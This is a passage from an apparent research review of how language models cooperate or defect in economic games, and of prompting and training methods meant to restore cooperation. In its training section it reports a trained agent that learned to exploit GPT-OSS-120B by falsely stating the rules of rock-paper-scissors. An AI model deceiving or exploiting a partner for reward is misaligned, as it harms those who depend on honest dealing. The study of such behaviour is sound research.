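The threshold shows when cooperation can be in a player's interest, but it doesn't predict when a model will cooperate. Defecting is the better choice at any d against a partner who always defects. Models also don't seem to apply the threshold reliably, since changing the chance of another round hardly affected cooperation in the repeated games that Tewolde and colleagues ran.

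Players' knowledge of when a game will end matters as much as its actual length. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages played a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds and cooperated in 89% to 95% of their valid choices. The prompt showed only the current round number. Players who don't know when a game will end can have good reason to cooperate, so this cooperation rate is compatible with sound reasoning. An earlier version of the paper instead described the length as random, with an upper limit that the players knew. With a known limit, backward induction predicts defection throughout, so the same cooperation would have looked like a failure to reason.

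### Generous and extortionate partners

De Melo and colleagues tested whether models cooperate when their partner reciprocates. Each model played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, against a program presented as a human participant. The program followed either a generous rule, which always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection, or an extortionate rule, which often exploited the model and cooperated just enough to encourage it to keep cooperating.

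Before the first round, the model read that its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. After each round, it saw a picture of the partner's face, which reacted to the outcome in a cooperative, competitive or neutral way. The experiment had 18 conditions. The reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, each played 10 games per condition. The non-reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, played 39 games per condition.

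The reasoning models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The comparison group, which combines non-reasoning models with people who played the game in an earlier study, averaged 74.4% with generous partners. The paper reports 33.4% for this group with extortionate partners, but that is the same figure it gives for partners with a competitive reputation, and its other averages imply roughly 18% to 26%. So the reasoning models cooperated much more than the comparison group when the partner cooperated back, and probably about as little when it did not.

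Reputation still affected the reasoning models, which cooperated in 61.9% of rounds when the partner's reputation was cooperative and 41.5% when it was competitive. The faces, which had shifted the earlier average by 11 points, had no overall effect on these models. A partner's past moves are better evidence of what it will do than its facial expression, so a model that reasons well about its partner should rely more on past moves.

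Defecting against the extortionate partner was not obviously self-interested. A standard extortionate rule ties the two players' payoffs together, so in a long game the other player earns most by always cooperating, though the extortioner earns even more. The models mostly played tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. In one game, Claude explained that it was defecting to show it would not tolerate exploitation. That makes sense against a partner who can learn, but this one was a fixed program. The models may have given up points to resist unfair treatment, as people do when they reject low offers in the ultimatum game.

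The models were told which round was last, and defecting in that round earns more whatever the partner does. The table shows how many of 30 games with a generous partner ended in cooperation.

| Model | Cooperative reputation | Unknown reputation | Competitive reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26 | 20 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With generous partners, GPT-4o cooperated in the last round of 72% of its games, and people did in 52%. GPT-5.2 never did, although it had cooperated with the same partners for most of the game. A payoff maximizer would do the same, and Affonso found a similar switch in Gemini 3 Pro. The average of 91.2% therefore combines cooperation that continued after it no longer raised the player's payoff with cooperation that stopped at that point.

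This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because, as de Melo and colleagues point out, the two groups of models also differ in training data, size and safety training. The reasoning models also had to explain every decision. The researchers collected the non-reasoning models' explanations in separate runs because asking for an explanation can change a choice. Affonso likewise found that R1 cooperated more than V3, but those are two separate models as well.

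### What the harmony game shows

The harmony game tests whether a model understands the payoffs, because neither the partner's reputation nor its moves should affect the model's choice. The non-reasoning models cooperated only about 60% of the time in five games per condition, and their choices still followed the partner's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated reason for choosing blue was that it would earn at least 7 points, but blue earns only 3 if the partner also chooses it.

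All three reasoning models cooperated in every round. Each played 18 games, one per condition, at high or maximum reasoning effort. With so few games, any one model's true share of games with a lapse could still be as high as 15%, but the difference from 60% is too large to be chance. GPT-5.2 correctly argued that green earns more whichever project the partner picks.

De Melo and colleagues then ran another game per condition at the lowest reasoning effort. The only lapse was by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which switched to blue in the fifth round after its partner had chosen blue four times in a row. Claude correctly stated that both would get only 3 points if the partner chose blue again, and it knowingly gave up points in the hope of changing the partner's behaviour. GPT-5.2 cooperated throughout at low effort, but it slightly misstated the logic in one explanation by describing green as only weakly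 better than blue.

The newer models did nearly as well with little reasoning as with a lot, so most of the improvement probably came from training rather than from longer reasoning about each choice. But the study never turned reasoning off, so it can't show how much a small amount of reasoning contributes.

A trained reasoning stage isn't enough by itself either. The researchers also tested six open models with 9 to 35 billion parameters, including thinking versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and none cooperated fully in the harmony game.

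### Reasoning effort when the partner is similar

A player who knows that its partner will make the same choice has a reason to cooperate even in a one-shot dilemma, because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection. This can also hold if the partner only usually makes the same choice. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the partner makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating yields 2s on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half.

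This argument is controversial, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. But it gives a second setting where a model that calculates its own expected payoff may cooperate. With these payoffs the threshold is one half, as in the repeated game, though the two thresholds can differ for other payoffs.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize their own points and gave them a percentage showing how similar the other player's decision-making was to theirs. They ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort, from none to high, and collected 10 answers for each percentage. At the lowest level, the prompt also asked for a decision with no written reasoning.

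At every effort level, Gemini defected when similarity was low and cooperated when it was high. The switch was spread over the widest range of percentages at low effort, while at high effort it was sharp and close to the calculated rule of defecting below 50% and cooperating above it. More reasoning should therefore raise cooperation when similarity is above 50% and reduce it when similarity is below 50%.

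These results come from a single model. With 10 answers, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points. A gradual switch could also mean that the model was unsure how to interpret the percentage.

### Planning ahead in a repeated game

In a repeated dilemma, a model has to compare whole sequences of rounds, and even careful reasoning can focus on the wrong thing. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, compared three ways for Qwen 3.5-27B to choose a move.

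- **Direct answer.** The model reads the rules and the history and names its move, with its usual reasoning switched off.
- **Predict, then act.** The model first predicts the opponent's next move, then chooses its own.
- **Infer and plan.** The model reads the history and names the strategy it thinks the opponent is following, from a short list. The procedure then simulates a set of candidate plans against that strategy and follows the one that earns most.

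Two copies of the model played each game 20 times. Every game lasted at least 200 rounds, and after that each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and −5 for cooperating against a defector. With these payoffs, cooperation can be in each player's interest if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4, which is well below 75%.

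The prompt described a cooperative plan and told each player to expect the other to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan was for a cheated player to defect for three rounds and then forgive. Kang also used a trading game in which a seller chooses between high and low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. A low-quality sale gives the seller 4 and the buyer −1, while a high-quality sale gives each of them 3. The table shows how often both players followed the cooperative plan in rounds 190 to 200.

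| Game | Direct answer | Predict, then act | Infer and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Trading game | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs not stated | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Trading game, payoffs not stated | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

In the last two rows, the players had to work out the payoffs from their own points, which the experimenter had made slightly random. The planning method did worse there, but still far better than the other two methods.

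Predicting the opponent's next move doesn't raise cooperation, because defecting is the best reply for that round whatever the prediction. This holds even when the model is told to expect cooperation, since defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and cooperating earns 3.

Over four rounds, a player who always cooperates earns 12 points. A player who defects in the first round earns 5 points and can't gain any more during the three rounds of retaliation that follow. A method that looks only one round ahead doesn't compare these totals, even if its prediction is accurate.

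Kang proves that the planning method leads players close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, but only for cases where the list of strategies includes the opponent's real one and the player can come to recognise it. For the one-step method, the proof guarantees only an equilibrium of the single round, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

The experiment supports the explanation that short-sighted reasoning causes some defection, but doesn't show that more reasoning would fix this. The procedure simulated the plans, so the model never had to think of comparing them on its own. The prompt also named the cooperative plan, and a pair of models without that hint might settle on mutual defection. Kang didn't test Qwen with its normal trained reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning model plans this far ahead without help.

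### Conditions to check in a given game

These checks apply to games with two choices for each player. They show whether a model that reasons well about its own payoff has a reason to cooperate.

1. **Compare the payoffs for each choice the others could make.** If cooperating earns more every time, the model should always cooperate. Lapses suggest that it misread the payoffs or was trying to influence its partner.
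2. **If the better choice depends on the others, find the break-even belief.** In the stag hunt above, this is a two-thirds chance that the partner hunts the stag. Then look for anything in the prompt or the history that would justify that much confidence.
3. **If defecting always earns more in a single round, compare the chance of another round with (T − R)/(T − P).** Use the chance that the prompt states, not the one in the program that runs the game. If the players know which round is last, a payoff maximizer will defect there, even against a partner who has always cooperated.
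4. **Check that the partner responds.** The players need to meet again, see each other's past moves, and punish defection for long enough to cancel what it gains. If a partner will cooperate regardless, better reasoning favours exploiting it.
5. **Check how many rounds the model compares.** A trace that lists only the payoffs of the current round will end in defection even when the first four conditions favour cooperation. The trace should compare totals over several rounds and include how the partner will react.
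6. **Check who the model thinks it is playing.** If the prompt says that the partner is a copy or a close match, some models will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, and higher reasoning effort may make the switch sharper. A test without that information won't predict how the model behaves with it.

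## Restoring cooperation through prompts

A user who can't retrain a model or change the rules of a game can still change the prompt. Researchers have tested prompts ranging from one sentence about the group's goal to a list of the exact steps to take. The more closely a prompt specifies what to do, the less a cooperative choice shows about the model, because it may only be following instructions. Many of these experiments used GPT-4 or other non-reasoning models, so their results may not apply to models that defect after reasoning.

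### Stating the group's goal

Yadav and colleagues stated the group's goal in every prompt of their free-help task, so their results can't show how much stating it helped. Even with the goal stated, the reasoning model o3 withheld information.

In the ten-round trust game of Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, o3-mini, another reasoning model, sent the most generous receiver almost everything when told to be helpful, but very little when told to maximize profit. Sending the money was also the most profitable choice, so o3-mini should have sent it under both prompts.

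### Predicting the other player first

Social chain of thought prompts a model to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4, a non-reasoning model, in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 could predict the moves of a partner that alternated between the options, yet it kept choosing its own favourite. When prompted to use its prediction in choosing a move, it began to alternate from the fifth round.

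The researchers then had 195 people play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the extra step. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher when GPT-4 used the extra step. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose only slightly (a regression coefficient of 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.42), and people's scores did not detectably change.

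The prompt has less effect in a dilemma because defecting is the best reply whatever the model predicts the other player will do. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got none. *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, uses a version of the prompt that asks which option is "best to choose for you", and in a single-round dilemma that is defecting.

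For the same reason, the predict-then-choose method that Kang tried on Qwen 3.5-27B largely failed to sustain cooperation. Neither test used a trained reasoning stage.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

A universalization prompt instructs the model to consider what would happen if every player acted as it is about to. Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced it for simulated societies of language models in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), and Yadav and colleagues cite it as a prompt that helps agents sustain cooperation in dilemmas. *Cooperate or Collapse* first appeared in April 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so its evidence is about non-reasoning models.

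The prompt changes which outcomes the model compares. In the four-player public goods game, a player who imagines everyone making the same choice doesn't consider what they would gain by being the only one not to contribute, so they contribute.

A model that reasons well may notice that the other players won't copy its choice. In the experiment by Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash at high reasoning effort cooperated only when the prompt said that its partner's decision-making was similar enough to its own. This suggests that universalization would affect such a model less than it affected GPT-4-era models, unless the model took it as a moral instruction. Testing this would require comparing the prompt's effect at several levels of reasoning effort.

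### Stressing the long term

A prompt can also tell the model to think about later rounds. The prompts in *The Memory Curse* and in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's 50-round dilemma included this instruction, and cooperation still fell. Neither experiment tested the same prompt without the instruction, so cooperation might have been even lower without it.

*Coopshift* comes closer to a test because it varied the probability of another round stated in the prompt. When another round was likely, models showed more restraint in the resource-sharing game, but their contributions to the public good hardly changed. GPT-4 also did not change its play when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round.

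In Kang's experiment, Qwen mostly ignored the cooperative plan in its prompt when it answered directly, but mostly followed it when the procedure compared whole plans for it. Asking a reasoning model to add up its payoffs over several rounds, including the effect of the partner's retaliation, is therefore more promising than only asking it to think ahead. It remains unclear whether a model would do this calculation correctly.

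### Assigning a prosocial role

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* assigned models a greedy, fair or selfless belief before an ultimatum game over $10. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer could make another, for up to five rounds. The study covered 2,700 games with six models, including two reasoning models (o3-mini and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs).

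The agents usually picked a strategy that matched their role. Greedy proposers opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 cases, fair ones with a fair strategy in 848 of 900, and selfless ones with a generous strategy in 740 of 899. But greedy proposers ended with only 60% to 64% of the money on average, while the researchers expected a greedy person to get at least 70%. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences makes models less likely to go to extremes, but they did not compare models before and after that training.

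The study scores how closely each agent matches a person with the same belief, so a greedy agent that demands 70% gets a perfect score. This score measures how well a model plays a role, and only the fair and selfless roles are relevant to restoring cooperation. Reasoning models had no clear advantage or disadvantage. Of the six models, o3-mini's opening offers were the second closest to the human norms, and the R1-trained Qwen's were the fifth closest.

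The same study tried theory-of-mind prompts, which ask a model to state its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Predicting the other player's mental state brought opening offers 0.16 closer to the human norm, on the study's scale, than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did. Answering with no reasoning brought them 0.14 closer, so little of the gain came from thinking about the other player. Replacing the fair belief with a greedy one moved offers 0.62 away from the norm. Most of the reasoning effects disappeared once the analysis accounted for dependence between games.

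A prompt can imply a role through its story without naming one. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma presented as an interaction between friends. It cooperated, reasoning that a single meeting left no later chance to repair broken trust. In standard game theory, the lack of future meetings is a reason to defect.

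### Spelling out the steps

Yadav and colleagues used the most explicit prompt in this group. It told agents to request all the information they needed, send information to anyone who asked, and submit tasks as soon as they could. Besides changing the instructions, they tested the payment for sharing that nearly tripled o3's output. They also tried hiding other agents' revenue, public system messages and the agent's own past thoughts, in case these encouraged competition. The table shows the average number of tasks finished, compared with 204 for the program that always shared.

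| Model | Group goal only | With the steps | With payment | With less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
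| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The first five are reasoning models, GPT-4.1-mini is not, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 can run with or without reasoning. The steps helped GPT-5-mini and R1 most, and R1 went from far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to slightly ahead of it.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit steps fix incompetence and payments fix unwillingness to share. The results for o3 fit this conclusion, since it gained far more from the payment. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini gained more from the steps, even though the paper's own test found that they were also unwilling to share. GPT-4.1-mini, the least competent model, still finished fewer than 20 tasks with the steps.

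The steps also didn't make o3 much more willing to share. With them, it answered 56.5% of requests, compared with a baseline of 60.1% in one of the paper's tables and 48.1% in another. It improved more at submitting finished tasks, going from 44.6% to 73.3% of those it could complete.

Hiding information had the least consistent effect. Yadav and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 lost output because strong cooperators rely on public signals, but with five runs per condition, the confidence intervals with and without the information overlap. The change also removed three things at once, so the other models' gains can't be attributed specifically to the missing revenue figures.

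### How these prompts fail

Small changes in wording can change the result. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, and mutual cooperation stayed at 10% or less in all but two versions of the prompt, both of which expressed the payoffs in coins. In the ultimatum study, by contrast, changing the prompt template made no significant difference.

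More accurate information can lead to less cooperation, because telling a model that its partner is forgiving can also reveal that the partner is easy to exploit. When told that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to forgive. When told that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. This was the best reply, earning 5 + 9 × 10 = 95 points, whereas cooperating from the second round would have earned 5 + 9 × 8 = 77.

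A model that cooperates when prompted may only be following instructions. The agents in the ultimatum game followed the greedy role even more reliably than the selfless one, so prompting a model to be generous does not stop a later prompt from making it greedy. Following instructions may be enough for a user who controls every prompt the agent reads.

The cooperative agent can also lose badly. The table gives an agent's total over ten rounds with Akata and colleagues' payoffs.

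| The agent | Partner always defects | Partner copies the agent's last move | Partner defects once, then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| Cooperates first, then copies the partner | 45 | 80 | 74 |
| Always defects | 50 | 55 | 95 |

Suppose some partners copy the agent's last move and the rest always defect. An agent prompted to cooperate unconditionally scores higher than one that always defects only if more than two thirds of partners are copiers. If the agent is prompted to reciprocate, one sixth is enough. A prompt should therefore ask for cooperation that depends on what the partner does.

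Finally, other players may not use the prompt. Yadav and colleagues gave the steps to all ten agents, but a company can do this only with its own agents. In a public goods game, each owner earns most when all the other owners add the prompt and they don't, so choosing a prompt is a social dilemma, as choosing between GPT-4o and o1 was.

### A short test for a cooperative prompt

1. Run the model with the original prompt, the cooperative prompt, a neutral addition of the same length, and an addition that asks for the opposite. If the last one moves the model just as far towards defection, the prompt works by obedience.
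2. Repeat each condition with reasoning on and off. A prompt that works only with reasoning off won't help a reasoning model.
3. Write at least five versions of the cooperative prompt, and change the option labels and the units of payment. Report the worst version as well as the average.
4. Pair the model with a copy that has the prompt, a copy that lacks it, and the three fixed partners in the table above. Against the partner that always defects, a reciprocating agent should score about 45 of the 50 points available. A score near zero means that anyone can exploit it.
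5. Include a game in which contributing harms the group. With four players and a multiplier of 0.8, everyone ends with 0.8 endowments if all contribute and 1 if all keep. A model that still contributes is responding to the word "cooperate" and ignoring the payoffs.

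## Restoring cooperation through training

Training changes the model itself, so its effects can carry over to prompts that don't mention cooperation, whereas a prompt affects only the agents that read it. Developers can change what the model is rewarded for, how it learns from the players it meets, or what kind of reasoning it learns to imitate.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning teaches defection

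Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it did better than the average attempt and less likely if it did worse. Researchers call the difference from the average the action's advantage.

Take a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Suppose two learners each cooperate half the time. Cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so the overall average is 2.25. Cooperating has an advantage of −0.75 and defecting has one of +0.75, and training makes both learners defect more. In general, if a learner cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, then

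expected payoff = 3xy + (1 − x)(1 + 4y)

A small increase in x changes this payoff by −(1 + y) times the increase. The change is negative for every y, so each update pushes the learner towards defection, however cooperative its partner is.

The same thing happens when the partner is a copy of the learner, because the algorithm treats the partner as fixed and credits each player only with the effect of its own move. If it accounted for both copies changing together, y would equal x and the payoff would be 1 + 3x − x², which rises all the way to x = 1, so both copies would learn to cooperate.

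In a repeated game, cooperating can benefit a player whose partner reciprocates. But a learner gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that doesn't yet reciprocate, so two learners can settle into defection before either learns to reciprocate. Language models might avoid this because they often start out cooperative.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether that starting point is enough. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by having each play ten-round games against copies of itself, rewarding each player for its own score. They used three games:

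- **A repeated prisoner's dilemma** with the payoffs above. The prompt did not name the game, and the options were A and B.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split**, in which two players divide ten coins. Each has a secret rock, paper or scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then claim coins, and if they claim more than ten in total, the program splits the coins in proportion to the claims.

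In Trust-and-Split, honest players who leave all the coins to whoever has the winning hand earn 100 points in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 50. If both players always claim everything, each gets five coins a round, worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, an average of 27.5.

All the models ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games. Some Qwen models did better for a while before dropping to that level. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other their hands truthfully and then claimed all the coins.

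### Changing the reward

The most direct remedy is to reward something other than the model's own score. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma 2, a non-reasoning model with 2 billion parameters, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They trained it with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. One reward was the model's own payoff. Another, called utilitarian, was the sum of both players' payoffs. A third, called deontological, penalized defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round and was otherwise zero.

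With the payoffs above, the rewards for a single round are as follows:

| Reward | Both cooperate | Only the partner cooperates | Only the model cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

When the reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the model towards cooperation, even in a one-shot game. But cooperating adds 1 to the reward against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, so the model has a stronger incentive to cooperate with partners who exploit it than with partners who cooperate. The deontological reward is neutral after a partner defects, so it doesn't teach the model to retaliate either.

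Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to play selfishly, then switched it to a moral reward, and it unlearned the selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that those games are too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to prove that the model learned a general principle. The model also answered with only an action and no written reasoning. It might stop cooperating if prompted to think first, since a few written reasoning steps were enough to make GPT-4o defect.

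Developers can also train a model without a reward, by having it imitate choices calculated from a formula. Besides its selfish model, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* trained a moral version of GPT-4o this way. The moral version follows an economic theory in which a player weighs its own payoff against the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. The training builds the idea behind the universalization prompt into the model.

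*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that moral training can leave a model open to exploitation. Piche and colleagues measured this in Trust-and-Split by pairing cooperative agents, trained on the sum of both players' scores, with greedy agents, trained on their own score. Two cooperative agents playing each other earned 49.9 points each per round, almost the maximum. When a cooperative agent played a greedy one, the cooperative agent earned 17.5 points per round and the greedy agent earned 50.6.

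### Rewarding reciprocity

The remedy that Piche and colleagues propose, Advantage Alignment, teaches an agent to treat its partner according to how the game has gone so far. It keeps the agent's own score as the goal but adds a term to the credit that each move receives:

credit in round t = A(t) + β × γ × B(t) × [γA(t − 1) + γ²A(t − 2) + …]

Here A is the agent's advantage, which is how much better it did from that round on than in comparable games. B is the same measure for the partner. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, which is below 1, gives more weight to recent rounds.

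With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose advantage was +1 in the previous round gets extra credit of 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 for a move that gives its partner an advantage of +2. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was −1, the extra credit for the same move is −0.81. So training strengthens moves that help the partner after rounds that went well for the agent, and moves that hurt the partner after rounds that went badly for the agent.

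In a game with only one round, the bracket is empty and the formula reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The method therefore can't teach cooperation in one-shot dilemmas, where many of the drops in cooperation with reasoning appear.

The researchers also changed the training partners. In half of the games, the agent played an earlier version of itself, so that it didn't adapt only to its own latest behavior. Even with these older partners, every run without the extra term still turned greedy. With the extra term, the older partners made a large difference in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without them ended at greedy payoffs, but little difference in the other two games.

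The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model, eight times from different random starting points. This table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| What the agent was trained on | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' total | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

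Agents trained to maximize the total score do best together, but greedy agents outscore them in any mixture of the two, because greedy agents score higher against both kinds of partner. Advantage Alignment agents outscore greedy ones when they make up more than about a tenth of the population. That threshold is low, but these averages come from one game.

In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents earned more than partners who always cooperated, 44.9 points to 37.1. A greedy partner earned 30.0 against the trained agents, so a partner does better by cooperating.

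Piche and colleagues confirmed this by holding an Advantage Alignment agent fixed and training a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent learned to cooperate. When they did the same with GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model run at low effort, the new agent learned to exploit it. After about 50 training steps it was earning more, sometimes by misstating the rules of rock-paper-scissors. It would say that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B would accept this and claim fewer coins. In the example the researchers examined, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider whether its partner was lying. GPT-5 nano was exploitable in the same way, but they ran that test only once.

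They also tried a prompt that told the untrained model to copy its partner's last move. The prompt worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the two games where a player has to work out what counts as cooperation.

The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned the greedy 27.5 points in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 combines near-complete success with complete failure. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, broke down and produced malformed text. The strength β also needs tuning for each game. If it is too low, the agents turn greedy. If it is too high, they can gain credit by doing badly themselves, because the product of an agent's negative advantage and its partner's negative advantage is positive.

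### Changing the style of reasoning

Both of these approaches train a model on the results of its choices. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues instead trained a model on examples of reasoning. They found that cooperation usually fell as models saw more past rounds, and suspected that the models had stopped thinking about the future.

The first analysis counted words from two lists in more than 378,000 reasoning traces. One list contained forward-looking terms such as "future" and "reputation", and the other contained defensive or backward-looking terms such as "risk" and "pattern". When models could see 80 past rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the listed words found in the combinations of model and game where cooperation held up, and 34% in those where it fell.

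To test whether this style causes cooperation, they trained Mistral-7B, a non-reasoning model whose cooperation had fallen in all four games. The training examples were traces that six models had written in the public goods game. The selection went as follows:

1. A keyword search kept traces with forward-looking terms and discarded about 28% of the total.
2. Llama-3.3-70B scored 12,000 of the remaining traces from 0 to 10 for forward-looking content, logical coherence and specific use of the history. Only traces with at least 9, 9 and 7 stayed, which left 5,124.
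3. A second word count removed traces in which forward-looking terms didn't outnumber the defensive ones, leaving 4,285.
4. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers kept at most three traces with the same opening, leaving 1,843. They used 1,751 for training and the rest to check it.

None of these steps depended on whether the trace ended in cooperation. The researchers then used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows cooperation rates (%) with 80 past rounds visible.

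| Game | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 | 14.7 |
| Public goods game | 50.3 | 99.9 | 49.6 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 | 65.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 | 79.3 |

The model trained only on the public goods game, so the other three rows measure transfer. Cooperation was least stable in the traveler's dilemma, where between 12% and 25% of runs still collapsed into undercutting at some history lengths.

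#### What the 98% figure means

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't rule out that the model simply learned which action to take, because 98% of the selected traces ended in cooperation. Fine-tuning on a trace teaches the model to reproduce all of it, including the final choice, which was almost always "contribute". Mistral might have become just as cooperative if the reasoning before that choice had been about something else.

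The word lists add to the problem because a filter built on them selects arguments for cooperating as well as concern for the future. The forward-looking list includes "mutual cooperat", "maintain cooperat" and "win-win", and the defensive list includes "exploit" and "betray".

The researchers' best reply is that the training transferred to other games. The cooperative answer was A0 in the public goods game but A3 in the traveler's dilemma, so memorising an answer label can't explain the gain in the traveler's dilemma. The trust game is weaker evidence, because its cooperative answer was also A0. The researchers make the same argument for the prisoner's dilemma, which they say used the labels "Option A/B", but the prompts in their appendix use A0 and A1. Even in the traveler's dilemma, the model may have learned to choose whatever looks cooperative, which doesn't require looking ahead.

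Only about 37 of the 1,843 traces ended in defection, too few for a balanced training set. An easier control is to train a second copy of the model on cooperative traces with little forward-looking language. If it cooperates as much as the first, the increase in cooperation came mostly from the traces' cooperative endings.

In the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, Mistral also contributed 100% of the time when it gave only a decision, without reasoning. The training brought its contributions with reasoning back up to that level in this game.

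#### General ability and exploitation

The researchers checked that the training had not damaged the model's other abilities. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 33.0% to 35.4%. Its score fell from 48.9% to 48.2% on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and from 34.2% to 33.8% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. On HumanEval, another programming test, it solved four of 164 problems before the training (2.4%) and three after (1.8%), which is too few for this test to detect any damage.

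Liu and colleagues did not report any games between their trained model and a defector. A model that cooperates nearly 100% of the time with copies of itself may reciprocate, or it may cooperate with anyone. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the total score looked just as good until they played against a greedy partner. Liu and colleagues fairly describe their training as a probe of the cause, not a solution.

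### Larger reasoning models and later training

In these experiments, researchers trained GPT-4o and models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to cooperate. None of these is a reasoning model, and whether the methods would work on a frontier reasoning model is unknown. One method failed on Olmo 3 even though it had worked on another model of the same size. *MoralReason* uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning itself, but for moral decisions in general, not economic games. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, but the evidence from it covers only its role as a victim of exploitation.

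Training a reasoning model to give cooperative answers may not be enough, because a long trace gives it many opportunities to work out that defecting yields a higher payoff. Training would probably have to cover the trace as well as the answer, as in *The Memory Curse*, and include examples with partners who exploit cooperation.

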